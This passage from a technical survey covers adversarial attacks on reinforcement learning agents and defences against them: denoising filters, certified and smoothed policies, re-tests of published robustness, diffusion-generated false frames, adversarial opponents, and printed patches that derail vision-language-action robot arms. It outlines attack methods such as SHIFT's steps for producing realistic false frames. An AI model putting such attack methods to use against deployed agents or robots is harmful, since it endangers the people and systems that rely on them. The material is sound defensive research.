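*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter made of two neural networks. A detector checks whether the latest observation is abnormal. If it is, a denoiser estimates the true observation from the recent history, and the policy acts on that estimate. Otherwise the policy receives the observation unchanged.

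Both networks are variational autoencoders with a memory. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them, accurately only if the input follows patterns it has learned. In the variational kind, the program draws the compressed numbers at random from a normal distribution that the network specifies. The memory lets the network use earlier observations to evaluate each new one.

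The detector trains only on ordinary play, so it learns to rebuild sequences such as the joint angles of a robot in its normal stride. It raises the alarm if any number in the rebuilt observation $o'_t$ differs from the one it received by more than a threshold $C$:

$$\|o_t-o'_t\|_\infty > C$$

Training the denoiser requires altered observations paired with the true ones. To produce these pairs, the program records the finished policy in ordinary play, then computes attacks on the recording using MAD and descent on the Q-value. The robot never acts on a false observation, so it doesn't fall over while the program collects data, which would matter most for a physical robot. Xiong and colleagues also added the SA penalty to the denoiser's loss, treating the denoiser and the policy as one network but adjusting only the denoiser's weights.

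They tested the filter against the two attacks used in training and two others, SA-RL and a version of the luring attack. The table gives the clean return, followed by the lowest return under the four attacks. TD3 is a successor to DDPG, and the ATLA agents use PPO.

| Robot and budget | PPO without filter, lowest | PPO with filter | ATLA | TD3 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 217 | 3,201 / 2,615 | 3,220 / 1,761 | 3,506 / 2,219 |
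| Walker2d, 0.1 | −38 | 3,980 / 1,393 | 3,819 / 1,430 | 4,712 / 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 274 | 7,634 / 3,765 | 6,294 / 4,617 | 8,935 / 8,174 |
| Ant, 0.15 | −351 | 5,538 / 1,042 | 5,313 / 3,765 | 5,804 / 2,137 |
| Humanoid, 0.15 | 396 | 4,429 / 1,695 | 4,108 / 2,719 | 5,438 / 4,042 |

The filter helped against every attack on every robot, including the two attacks it had not trained on. Without an attack, it reduced return by at most 9%, because the detector was then right at least 95% of the time. Xiong and colleagues describe the results under attack as comparable to ATLA's, since the filtered agents had the higher worst return in five of ten comparisons. But four of those five involve TD3 agents, and when both agents use PPO, the filtered agent has the higher worst return only on Hopper.

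In these tests, the attacker didn't know about the filter. An attacker who does know can compute the attack through both the denoiser and the policy while keeping the detector's reconstruction error small. In the worst case, this lowered the return by a further 28%. But in 23 of 40 tests, the agent did better against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so these results suggest that the search for informed attacks was too weak. One reason may be that the filter's random sampling makes its gradients noisy.

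The filter relies on attacked observations looking different from ordinary ones. An attacker who keeps the rebuilding error below $C$ never triggers the alarm. If the attacker alters every observation, the history that the denoiser uses is also false.

### Recovering the state with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little noise at a time. DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor), a 2024 method, uses one to recover an agent's true state. It was designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and so can't practise against an attacker.

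During training, the program adds random noise to recorded states, and a model learns to remove it. While the agent is running, the model removes noise from the altered observation over several steps, using the states it recovered earlier and the agent's last action. The policy then acts on the result.

Because the model learns from random noise, it doesn't need examples of any particular attack. It relies on the recorded data covering the states the agent will reach and on the recovered history being roughly right. An error in one recovered state can carry over into the next, so DMBP trains on sequences of recovered states to limit the build-up of errors. A deliberate attack can also cause the model to recover a plausible but wrong state. In the earlier example of the car with an inexact GPS reading, two positions on the road may both fit the reading and the recent history, and no filter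 can determine which is real.

### Guaranteeing a single action

Neither kind of filter is proven to work against future attacks. The bounds used in training with convex relaxation can provide a proof for a single decision. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's choice. The share of decisions for which this holds, called the action certification rate, was 100% for the SA-DQN agent in the Pong test games.

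Randomised smoothing provides another way to certify an action. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. The average can change only gradually as the observation changes, so a clear lead for one action at the true observation must persist for some distance around it. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averaged Q-values, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The preferred action can't change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length stays below

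$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

Suppose a Pong agent's averaged Q-values are 0.90 for "down" and 0.85 for "stay", on a scale from −1 to 1. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, they are 0.95 and 0.925, and the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 0.10σ. If the second-best action had a value of −0.80, the guarantee would extend to 1.46σ. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the top two actions have nearly equal values and switching between them would do little harm. This means a low certification rate doesn't necessarily make an agent easy to defeat.

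CARRL, an earlier method for DQN agents, uses bounds to choose the action instead of checking it afterwards. It considers every state that could have produced the observation and picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value. If "down" could be worth as little as 0.2 in one of those states and "stay" is worth at least 0.6 in all of them, the agent stays. The car with the inexact GPS reading needs this kind of caution. But the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the Q-value, which may be wrong, and not to the reward the agent will earn, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

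### Why certified actions don't guarantee the return

If an attacker can't change any action in an episode, the return can't change either. Once the attacker can change even one action, this argument gives no useful limit on the loss. Suppose a Pong agent makes 100 decisions in a rally and the bounds certify 99 of them. If the uncertified decision comes just as the ball reaches the paddle, the attacker can make the agent lose the point by changing that decision alone.

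A changed action also takes the agent into situations that did not occur in the original episode. The certificates for the remaining steps apply to observations the agent may no longer receive, so a mistake early in the rally could lead to further uncertified decisions.

A program can follow these branches if it can simulate the game. CROP includes a search that tries the possible changes of action and records the lowest return it finds. With two possible actions at each uncertified step, 10 such steps give 1,024 paths to check, and 30 steps give more than a billion. The search works best when few actions can change. It isn't suited to a robot with continuous actions, where almost any change in the observation alters the torque slightly.

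### A guarantee for the whole episode

Kumar and colleagues avoid the search by letting individual actions change and bounding the total reward directly. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh noise to each observation before the policy receives it:

$$\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)=\pi(\cdot\mid o_t+\xi_t),\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The agent trains with this noise too. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode and can spend it at any time:

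$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\;B$$

Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a certain score when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it reaches that score with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

The guarantee works because the noise hides small changes. If the attacker shifts an observation by much less than σ, the agent could easily have received the same noisy observation without the attack, so the outcomes can't change much.

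Suppose the agent wins 95% of rallies without an attacker. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, it still wins with probability at least $\Phi(0.645)=0.74$ against an attacker whose budget equals σ. The guarantee is 0.87 for half that budget and 0.36 for twice that budget.

The bound also works for scores that build up over time. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 point for every step the pole stays up, up to 200. If it reaches step 200 with probability 0.95, it reaches each earlier step with at least that probability. An attack with a budget of σ can't lower any of these probabilities below about 0.74, so the average score stays at or above about 200 × 0.74 = 148.

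A bound of this form was already known for classifiers, but its proof doesn't cover an attacker who adapts during an episode. An agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't weaken the guarantee. In the worst case, the attacker can do no more damage than it would by using its whole budget to change one number in the first observation. They also constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact, so improving it requires assumptions about the game.

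### How large a budget the guarantee covers

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 episodes and used a lower limit with 95% confidence. Even if an agent won all 10,000, this limit would be about 0.9997, and the guaranteed chance of winning would fall below one half once the budget exceeded 3.4σ. Adding more noise raises σ, so the same budget is a smaller multiple of it, but the agent also plays worse, which lowers $p$.

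The method was tested on CartPole, Mountain Car, 250 steps of Freeway, and a one-point version of Pong that lasts about 100 steps. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average reward was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. This is good evidence that the guarantee can be useful in short tasks.

The budgets are much smaller than those in the Atari attacks described earlier, because each covers the whole episode. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a frame by one brightness level, 1/255, uses 0.33 of the budget, which is measured as Euclidean length. The same change in 100 frames uses 3.3. For a budget of 3.3 to equal one standard deviation of the noise, that standard deviation would have to be more than three times the difference between black and white, and the agent could hardly see the game. In CartPole, where an observation has four numbers, a budget of 0.6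 spread evenly over 200 steps allows each number to change by about 0.02.

The guarantee was not informative for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The bound allows for a game in which one perturbation ruins all future rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. An attacker who wants to affect every rally needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rallies, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow.

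Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the bound allows. The bound may be too pessimistic for these games, or the attacks may have been too weak. The attacker estimated the agent's response by averaging over 128 random draws of noise, but the agent acts on a single draw that the attacker can't predict.

### Guarantees for a cautious objective

An average return can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound a measure that penalises variation in the return $R$:

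$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E[R]+\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}[R],\qquad \beta<0$$

A more negative β makes the agent more cautious. With β = −0.5, an agent that always earns 10 scores 10, while one that earns 8 or 12 with equal probability scores about 9.1.

Their calculation builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average return by optimisation. Instead of trying individual attacks, the program considers all the ways an attack could change the probabilities of different episodes, up to a limit set by the budget. If the attacker's changes add up to at most ε, the total variation distance from ordinary play is at most

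$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

An attack budget of σ can lower the win rate by at most 38 percentage points, so an agent that wins 95% of the time would still win at least 57%. The bound of Kumar and colleagues gives 74% in the same case. For budgets measured by Euclidean length, Li and colleagues get a tighter limit by using a different measure of distance.

They derive these limits for an attacker who alters only the first observation. For the two kinds of budget they tested, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies the same limit on total variation even when the attacker spreads the changes over the episode.

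Li and colleagues trained agents with different values of β and compared the agents' guarantees in CartPole, in Lunar Lander (a spacecraft landing task) and in a problem about when to repair a machine. Cautious training generally raised the guaranteed score, even when that score was the ordinary average return. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

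The machine problem shows why. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine reaches its worst condition first. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so an attacker who makes the machine look healthier than it is has to keep up the deception for longer before the machine breaks down. An agent that is too cautious spends too much on repairs.

The improvement was clearest at large budgets, where the guarantee is least informative. In Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the formula above already gives 0.95, so the guaranteed score is close to the worst score the noisy agent could get without an attacker. Over most of the tested range, the comparison is therefore between the agents' worst outcomes. The published pseudocode applies the exponential after every reward instead of once to the total, which doesn't match the definition and may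 be a misprint.

### Does removing weights make a policy safer?

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it smaller and faster. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, connected it to the SA bound, which limits the lost return by how much a false observation can change the policy. They bounded that change with a number $\tilde L$, computed by multiplying together a measure of the size of the weights in each layer:

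$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\epsilon$$

Here α is the constant from the original SA bound, and $c$ depends on how random the policy's actions are. Removing a weight can't increase the size of any layer, so it can't increase $\tilde L$ or the bound.

The theorem doesn't show that the policy itself can't become less robust, despite the paper's title. The small network used earlier to explain convex relaxation is a counterexample. Its output was

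$$\mu=\max(0,\,2x-0.5)-2\max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

The torque stays at 0.5 for any input above 0.5, so at $x=0.6$ an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change it. Pruning the weight of −2 improves the guarantee by lowering $\tilde L$ from 5 to 2.2, but it also makes the policy more sensitive at $x=0.6$, where the same attacker can now vary the torque between 0.5 and 0.9.

The guarantee is also far too loose to be informative about the robots in the experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can lose at most 100, but $\alpha c$ is about 79,000 for the standard deviation of 0.1 that Pedley and colleagues used for actions. In Hopper, each of the 11 observed numbers can change by up to 0.075, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of 0.25. The bound would then be informative only if $\tilde L$ were below about 0.005, which would require a policy that barely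 reacts to its observations.

The case for pruning therefore rests on measured returns. Pedley and colleagues gradually pruned PPO agents while training them with the SA penalty, then tested them under random noise, a value-based attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. Removing the smallest weights raised average return under attack by 23% to 26% on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, at the best pruning level for each robot. Clean return stayed the same or rose.

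The results behind these averages varied widely across the five training runs. In the worst run, agents pruned this way did about as well as unpruned agents on HalfCheetah, 8% worse on Hopper and 47% worse on Walker2d. The best pruning level ranged from 30% of the weights on Hopper to 90% on HalfCheetah, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results, which makes the gains look larger. Unlike SA-RL and PA-AD, none of the four test attacks uses a trained attacking policy, so it isn't known whether the gains would hold against such attacks.

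## How far can the reported robustness be trusted?

An agent's return under attack reflects only the damage done by the attacks tested, and its worst-case return may be lower. PA-AD, for example, defeated an ATLA agent that had held up against every attack known in 2021. Published figures depend on how thoroughly researchers searched for attackers, how they averaged the results and what they allowed the attacker to change. Most of these figures also come from simulators.

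### A re-test with 2,328 attackers

Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD each train a neural network, so the damage they do depends on settings such as the learning rate. In the September 2026 paper that introduced Advis, Andam and colleagues tried many more settings than earlier studies had. They trained agents with six methods on three MuJoCo robots and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers: 432 from Robust Sarsa, 600 from SA-RL and 1,296 from PA-AD. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. The 2,328 attackers cover 776 distinct settings, each run with three random seeds.

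They also checked whether the same PA-AD settings work best against every defence. For each of six defences, they ranked 432 settings by how much each lowered the agent's return, and kept the strongest 5%, about 22. The six lists shared few settings. Researchers who tune an attack on one agent and reuse it on another may therefore conclude that the second agent is robust when the attack was badly tuned for it.

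Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Running the learned attackers took about 8,292 processor-hours per robot, or roughly 1,400 for each training method, whereas training an agent on HalfCheetah took between one and five hours. A smaller search can still be useful. When Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 randomly chosen Robust Sarsa settings, the strongest attack came close to the strongest from the full search but never beat it.

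The results below are for Hopper with a budget of 0.075. The spread is the standard deviation of the return under the most damaging attack.

| Training | Clean return | Lowest return under attack | Spread | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 3,555 | 1,129 | 917 | SA-RL |
| RADIAL | 3,487 | 859 | 52 | Robust Sarsa |
| WocaR-RL | 3,317 | 596 | 499 | Robust Sarsa |
| ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 52 | Robust Sarsa |
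| PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 71 | Robust Sarsa |
| Advis | 2,600 | 1,569 | 267 | SA-RL |

Every agent lost much of its return, from 40% for Advis to 82% for WocaR-RL. Robust Sarsa did the most damage in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and robot. SA-RL and PA-AD are stronger in theory, but their training evidently often fails to find the best attack. A test that leaves out Robust Sarsa, the simpler attack, can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

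The 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues provide a comparison for two of the methods. The table gives the lowest return under attack in each study, using ATLA without memory or the SA penalty.

| Training and robot | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SA penalty, Hopper | 1,076 | 1,129 |
| SA penalty, Walker2d | 2,908 | 401 |
| SA penalty, HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 3,796 |
| ATLA, Hopper | 976 | 869 |
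| ATLA, Walker2d | 2,213 | 222 |
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 2,170 | 343 |

The Hopper results held up well, but the Walker2d results fell by about 90%. The larger search for attackers may be one reason. The 2026 study also trained new agents in a newer version of the simulator, which may have contributed. Chance may have contributed too, since the Walker2d returns under attack had standard deviations of around 2,000. Separating these causes would require testing the original 2021 agents against the 2026 attackers.

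The ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all of them are vulnerable. Andam and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, and they chose each method's training settings by how well it did against the same attackers used in the reported results. They also left the SA penalty out of the rival methods to measure what each contributes alone. WocaR-RL normally includes a version of that penalty, and earlier work usually added it to the other rivals too. In the same researchers' paper on constrained training, where the rivals include the penalty, WocaR-RL and RADIAL both did better than Advis on Walker2d, though not on Hopper.

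Advis's lead over the SA penalty on Hopper also depends on the set-up. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, Advis scored 1,613 to the SA penalty's 1,363 at the usual budget, but only 1,116 to 1,079 at a budget of 0.1. When A3C replaced PPO as the training algorithm, the two methods scored almost the same, at 996 and 992.

### Mistakes in shared code

Much of the code in this field is based on the code Zhang and colleagues wrote for the SA penalty. The ATLA code builds on it, and the WocaR-RL code builds on ATLA's. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original code that all the later codebases had inherited.

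The mistake is in SGLD, the gradient search for the worst observation, which relies on random noise to get started. The noise should be proportional to the square root of the step size, which keeps it fairly large when the steps are small, but in the faulty version it nearly vanishes. Training begins with a tiny perturbation budget and the step size grows with the budget, so early in training the search hardly leaves its starting point and finds almost nothing to penalise.

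This doesn't invalidate the returns that researchers measured with other attacks, because those tests show how the finished agents behaved. But agents trained with SGLD had less practice than the published method implies, and training with a corrected search might make them more robust. Training with convex relaxation avoids the problem because it doesn't use SGLD. MAD looks for the same worst observation as the SA penalty, so a test that ran MAD with the faulty search may have been too easy.

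Other programs also differ from the papers that describe them. RADIAL's code minimises a different loss from the published one. WocaR-RL's code omits the weights meant to emphasise critical states. It also computes which actions an attacker could cause using a budget of 0.01 for every robot, although the usual test budgets are between 0.05 and 0.15. Its worst-case critic was therefore trained for attacks at least five times weaker than those in the usual tests. The published WocaR-RL results are real measurements, but they are weak evidence for the method as its paper describes it.

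### What an average hides

Suppose researchers test two agents against five attackers and get these returns:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Attacker 2 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacker 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Attacker 4 | 2,900 | 2,000 |
| Attacker 5 | 100 | 1,900 |
| Mean | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Median | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean of the worst two | 1,500 | 1,950 |
| Minimum | 100 | 1,900 |

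Agent A has the better mean and median, but an attacker who can test all five attacks beforehand will use the last, which leaves agent A with almost no reward. Both the minimum and the mean of the worst two show this weakness.

The numbers in the table above are invented, but Andam and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested five agents against 432 PA-AD attackers. An agent that failed catastrophically against some of the attackers had a higher mean and median return than one that never did. They recommend reporting the minimum together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over a chosen share of the strongest attackers. In the table, the mean of the worst two returns is the CVaR for a share of 40%.

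The minimum can only fall as researchers add attackers, so an agent that faced 30 attackers will tend to have a higher minimum than an equally robust agent that faced 2,328. CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst results, depends less on any single result, but the choice of share can change which method ranks higher. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the SA penalty when the average covered up to 2% of the attackers, and worse when it covered more.

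Even the minimum can leave out failures in this study. For each attacker, Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the returns and drops the lowest and highest quarters. If the robot fell immediately in a fifth of its episodes, the average could exclude all of those falls. Dropping the extremes makes the figures less sensitive to chance, but a developer who cares about rare accidents would also need to see the worst episodes.

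### Sensitivity in other directions

All these tests limit how much each input number can change. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, examined how training against such changes affects an agent's other weaknesses. She compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained with the SA penalty, using the Carlini–Wagner method to find the smallest perturbation that changed each agent's action.

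In the perturbations for the SA agents, more of the change was at low spatial frequencies, meaning that brightness varied gradually across the image, while those for the ordinary agents varied more from one pixel to the next. Korkmaz concluded that the SA agents may be more sensitive to gradual changes.

Korkmaz also found perturbations below 1/255 that changed the SA agents' actions, and described this as overcoming the certified defence. Her finding doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, which succeeded for every decision in the Pong test games, because her perturbation analysis used Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, and an agent trained with a certified method can still make many decisions that have no certificate.

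In another test, she set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the resulting change of action lowered the estimated Q-value:

$$K(i,j)=Q(o,a^*)-Q(o,a_{ij})$$

Here $a^*$ is the agent's usual choice and $a_{ij}$ is its choice when pixel $(i,j)$ is set to zero. To measure how concentrated this sensitivity is, she divided the sum of the values of $K$ by their Euclidean length. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest don't matter, the result is $\sqrt{k}$. In Pong it was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the SA agent, equivalent to about 2,500 and 4 equally important pixels. In Road Runner, the sensitive pixels also moved to a different part of the screen.

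So the training removed some weaknesses and created others. The concentration measure doesn't account for how large the drops are, so it doesn't show that the SA agent is more vulnerable overall. Setting a bright pixel to zero is also a far larger change than the training was meant to handle. Korkmaz later reports in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

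### Changing what the picture shows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that many defences look strong because they were tested against attacks that don't change what the image means. For example, changing pixels by a few brightness levels can't remove a pedestrian from a camera image. Their attack, SHIFT, removes the limit on pixel changes and requires only that the false image look realistic.

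The attacker first trains a diffusion model on ordinary play, so that it can generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. To produce a false frame, the attacker

1. starts from random noise and lets the model remove it in stages;
2. at each stage, shifts the image in the direction that lowers the Q-value, in the true state, of the action the victim would choose;
3. adjusts the image so that an autoencoder trained on ordinary frames can rebuild it accurately, which keeps it realistic.

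SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so an agent driving toward a crossing might see the real street with the pedestrian missing. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the earlier false frames, so the agent sees a consistent but imaginary journey. The car might appear to have passed the crossing when it is still approaching.

The table shows average returns over ten runs with an attack at every step. The defences are SA-DQN and the diffusion filter DMBP. AirSim is a driving simulator.

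| Task | Ordinary DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −20.8 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −375 / −337 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Under SHIFT, the SA agent lost every or nearly every point on Pong, though the same type of agent had won every point under PGD at 1/255. Both results can be right, because PGD at that limit can change each pixel by at most one brightness level, whereas SHIFT can make the ball appear somewhere else.

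On Freeway, Sun and colleagues compared SHIFT with other attacks on DP-DQN, a defence that combines a diffusion filter with a cautious policy. DP-DQN's return was 29.0 under both PGD and PA-AD, even with a budget of 15 brightness levels. It was 27.2 when the picture was rotated by one degree, a simple change from Korkmaz's later work. The return was 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. The rotation has a modest effect, but it needs no gradient, and a loosely mounted camera could cause it by accident.

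SHIFT's attacker knows the true state, the victim's policy and every defence in use, and it can replace the whole image. As the three-state example demonstrated, no policy that relies only on the image can be safe if an attacker can show any image. The results show that the pixel budget leaves out important attacks, but they don't show that a better defence could have stopped this one.

The false images can still reveal the attack. SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago disappear, and a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I also generates each frame without using the agent's latest action, so an agent that remembers its own moves might notice that the frame doesn't match them. Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between changing the meaning of an image, keeping it consistent with what the agent has already seen, and keeping it close to the true image.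 No attack they tested did best on all three.

### Sensors that matter more than others

The usual budget has a different problem on robots. It treats all sensor readings alike, but a budget that is strict enough for one reading can be needlessly strict for another. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error to one reading at a time while an ordinary PPO agent controlled Hopper. The agent scored 3,548 without an error and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's angular velocity.

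They propose a separate limit $r_i(s)$ for each reading $i$ in each state $s$. A developer chooses how much discounted return $J$ an attack may cost, called the tolerance $\beta$, and looks for the widest limits that respect it:

$$\max_r\;\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\le\beta\;\text{ for every attacker }\nu\text{ within the limits}$$

Here $\pi_\nu$ is the policy under attack. Solving this exactly is infeasible, but an approximation gives a simple formula:

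$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

The number $g_i$ measures how quickly a small error in the reading makes the agent's actions worse, and $M_i$ measures how strongly the effect grows with larger errors. The number $\kappa$ is the same for all readings and rises with the tolerance. Readings that matter a lot in the current state get tighter limits than those that matter little.

With a tolerance of 40 on Hopper, PA-AD had the following effect on the total reward per episode:

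| Training | No attack | PA-AD within the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,472 | 2,490 |
| SA penalty | 3,203 | 1,198 |
| ATLA | 3,228 | 924 |
| WocaR-RL | 3,358 | 1,663 |

The robust agents' larger losses don't mean that they are less robust than the ordinary one, because the limits on the errors adapt to each policy. The SA agent's limits were wider than the others' for almost every reading, so it faced larger errors. When all the agents faced the same fixed budget, the SA agent was clearly more robust. On HalfCheetah at a budget of 0.15, it lost at most 10 of its 349 points of discounted return, whereas the PPO agent lost 321 of 422. The Hopper results do show that an agent with good results at the usual budget can still fail when an attacker distributes larger errors carefully.

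The method doesn't guarantee that the loss from an attack stays within the tolerance. Across 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance, the measured loss stayed within it 77% of the time. One ATLA agent lost 128 with a tolerance of 40. Discounting also hides late failures. The SA agent on Hopper lost at most 31 in discounted return, well inside the tolerance, while its total reward fell by 63%. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its full value, so a fall halfway through an episode hardly affects the measure.

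### Attackers who can only act

Many real attackers can't alter the victim's sensor data. A hostile driver can cut in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the image from its camera. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied attackers who influence what the victim observes only through their own behaviour in a shared environment. The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents.

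The attacker plays as the opponent. It can run the victim and see its actions, but has no access to its weights. As in SA-RL, the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker learns with PPO. Training the attacker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed.

In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past another to reach a finish line. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the trained attacker stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The attacker lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, which observed its position, lost control of its own movements. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the attacker knelt in the centre of the ring, and one of the victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it.

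To confirm that the attack works through the victim's observations, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a typical starting position. This blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, but lost 78% of games against normal opponents, instead of 47%. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo tasks, so facing an unusual opponent isn't enough to explain the effect.

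Further training against the attacker protected the runner from that attacker, but repeating the attack method produced a new attacker that beat the retrained runner. The new attacker worked differently, by physically getting in the runner's way, so several rounds of training might protect against a wider range of attacks. Defences built around a perturbation budget offer no guarantee against these attacks, because the runner's observations are all accurate.

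### Tests on real machines

There is plenty of security research on reinforcement learning for driving, but most tests are run in simulation. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) trains an attacker against driving policies, starting by imitating successful attacks, and measures how often the car collides. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains a driver and an attacker in turn, much as ATLA does, and tests the driver on unprotected left turns in the traffic simulator SUMO. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) says digital attacks are preferred because they are flexible and easy to carry out.

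A simulated attack can also assume too much access. *STA* (2026) points out that standard attacks on reinforcement learning agents perturb each step separately and assume that the attacker controls every type of sensor. To fool a car that combines several types, an attacker has to falsify more readings and keep them consistent with one another over time. Published tests of such attacks on a real car with a policy trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find, though someone may have run one.

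The physical evidence is better for robot arms guided by vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and output the arm's movements. The attacker typically prints a patterned patch and places it in the camera's view. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the image and has to work from wherever the camera sees it.

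*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports tests on an industrial arm running the model OpenVLA. With the patch in view, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In *AttackVLA* (2025), an attack called TMA succeeded in 42.5% of trials on an arm running the model π0-fast, a lower rate than in simulation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that made a real arm move to a chosen position and stay there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

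An attack's success rate should be compared with how often the robot fails without an attack. In the simulated part of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 39.5% with a non-adversarial patch, and 100% with the optimised patch when the attacker knew the model's weights. Most of the added failures therefore came from the pattern, but blocking part of the view also caused some.

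The developers of OpenVLA and π0-fast trained them to imitate recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. This difference probably matters little for the attacks, since they exploit a network that turns pixels into actions, however it learned to do so. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, even build patches without knowing the model's architecture, by disrupting how it represents images internally, though they tested them only in simulation. The difference matters more for defences, because ATLA and WocaR-RL learn from rewards, which imitation doesn't use. These experiments therefore don't show whether either would protect a real robot.

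One defence has been tested on a physical robot arm. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks on some tasks and recorded how their weights changed. They averaged these changes, rescaled the result and added it to the image-processing part of another model, without further training under attack. With printed patches in view, the arm's average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%, so it still failed more than half the time.

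## Why are the same methods reused when the attacker disturbs actions?

An attacker who can't tamper with a robot's sensors may still tamper with its motors, and so change an action after the policy has chosen it. Researchers attack actions with the same gradient methods, limits on the size of the disturbance, and training loops that they use on observations. These tools work for both because an altered observation can harm an agent only by changing its actions.

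### False observations as a restricted action attack

If an attacker shows the agent an observation $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$, the agent behaves as though it had a different policy in that state:

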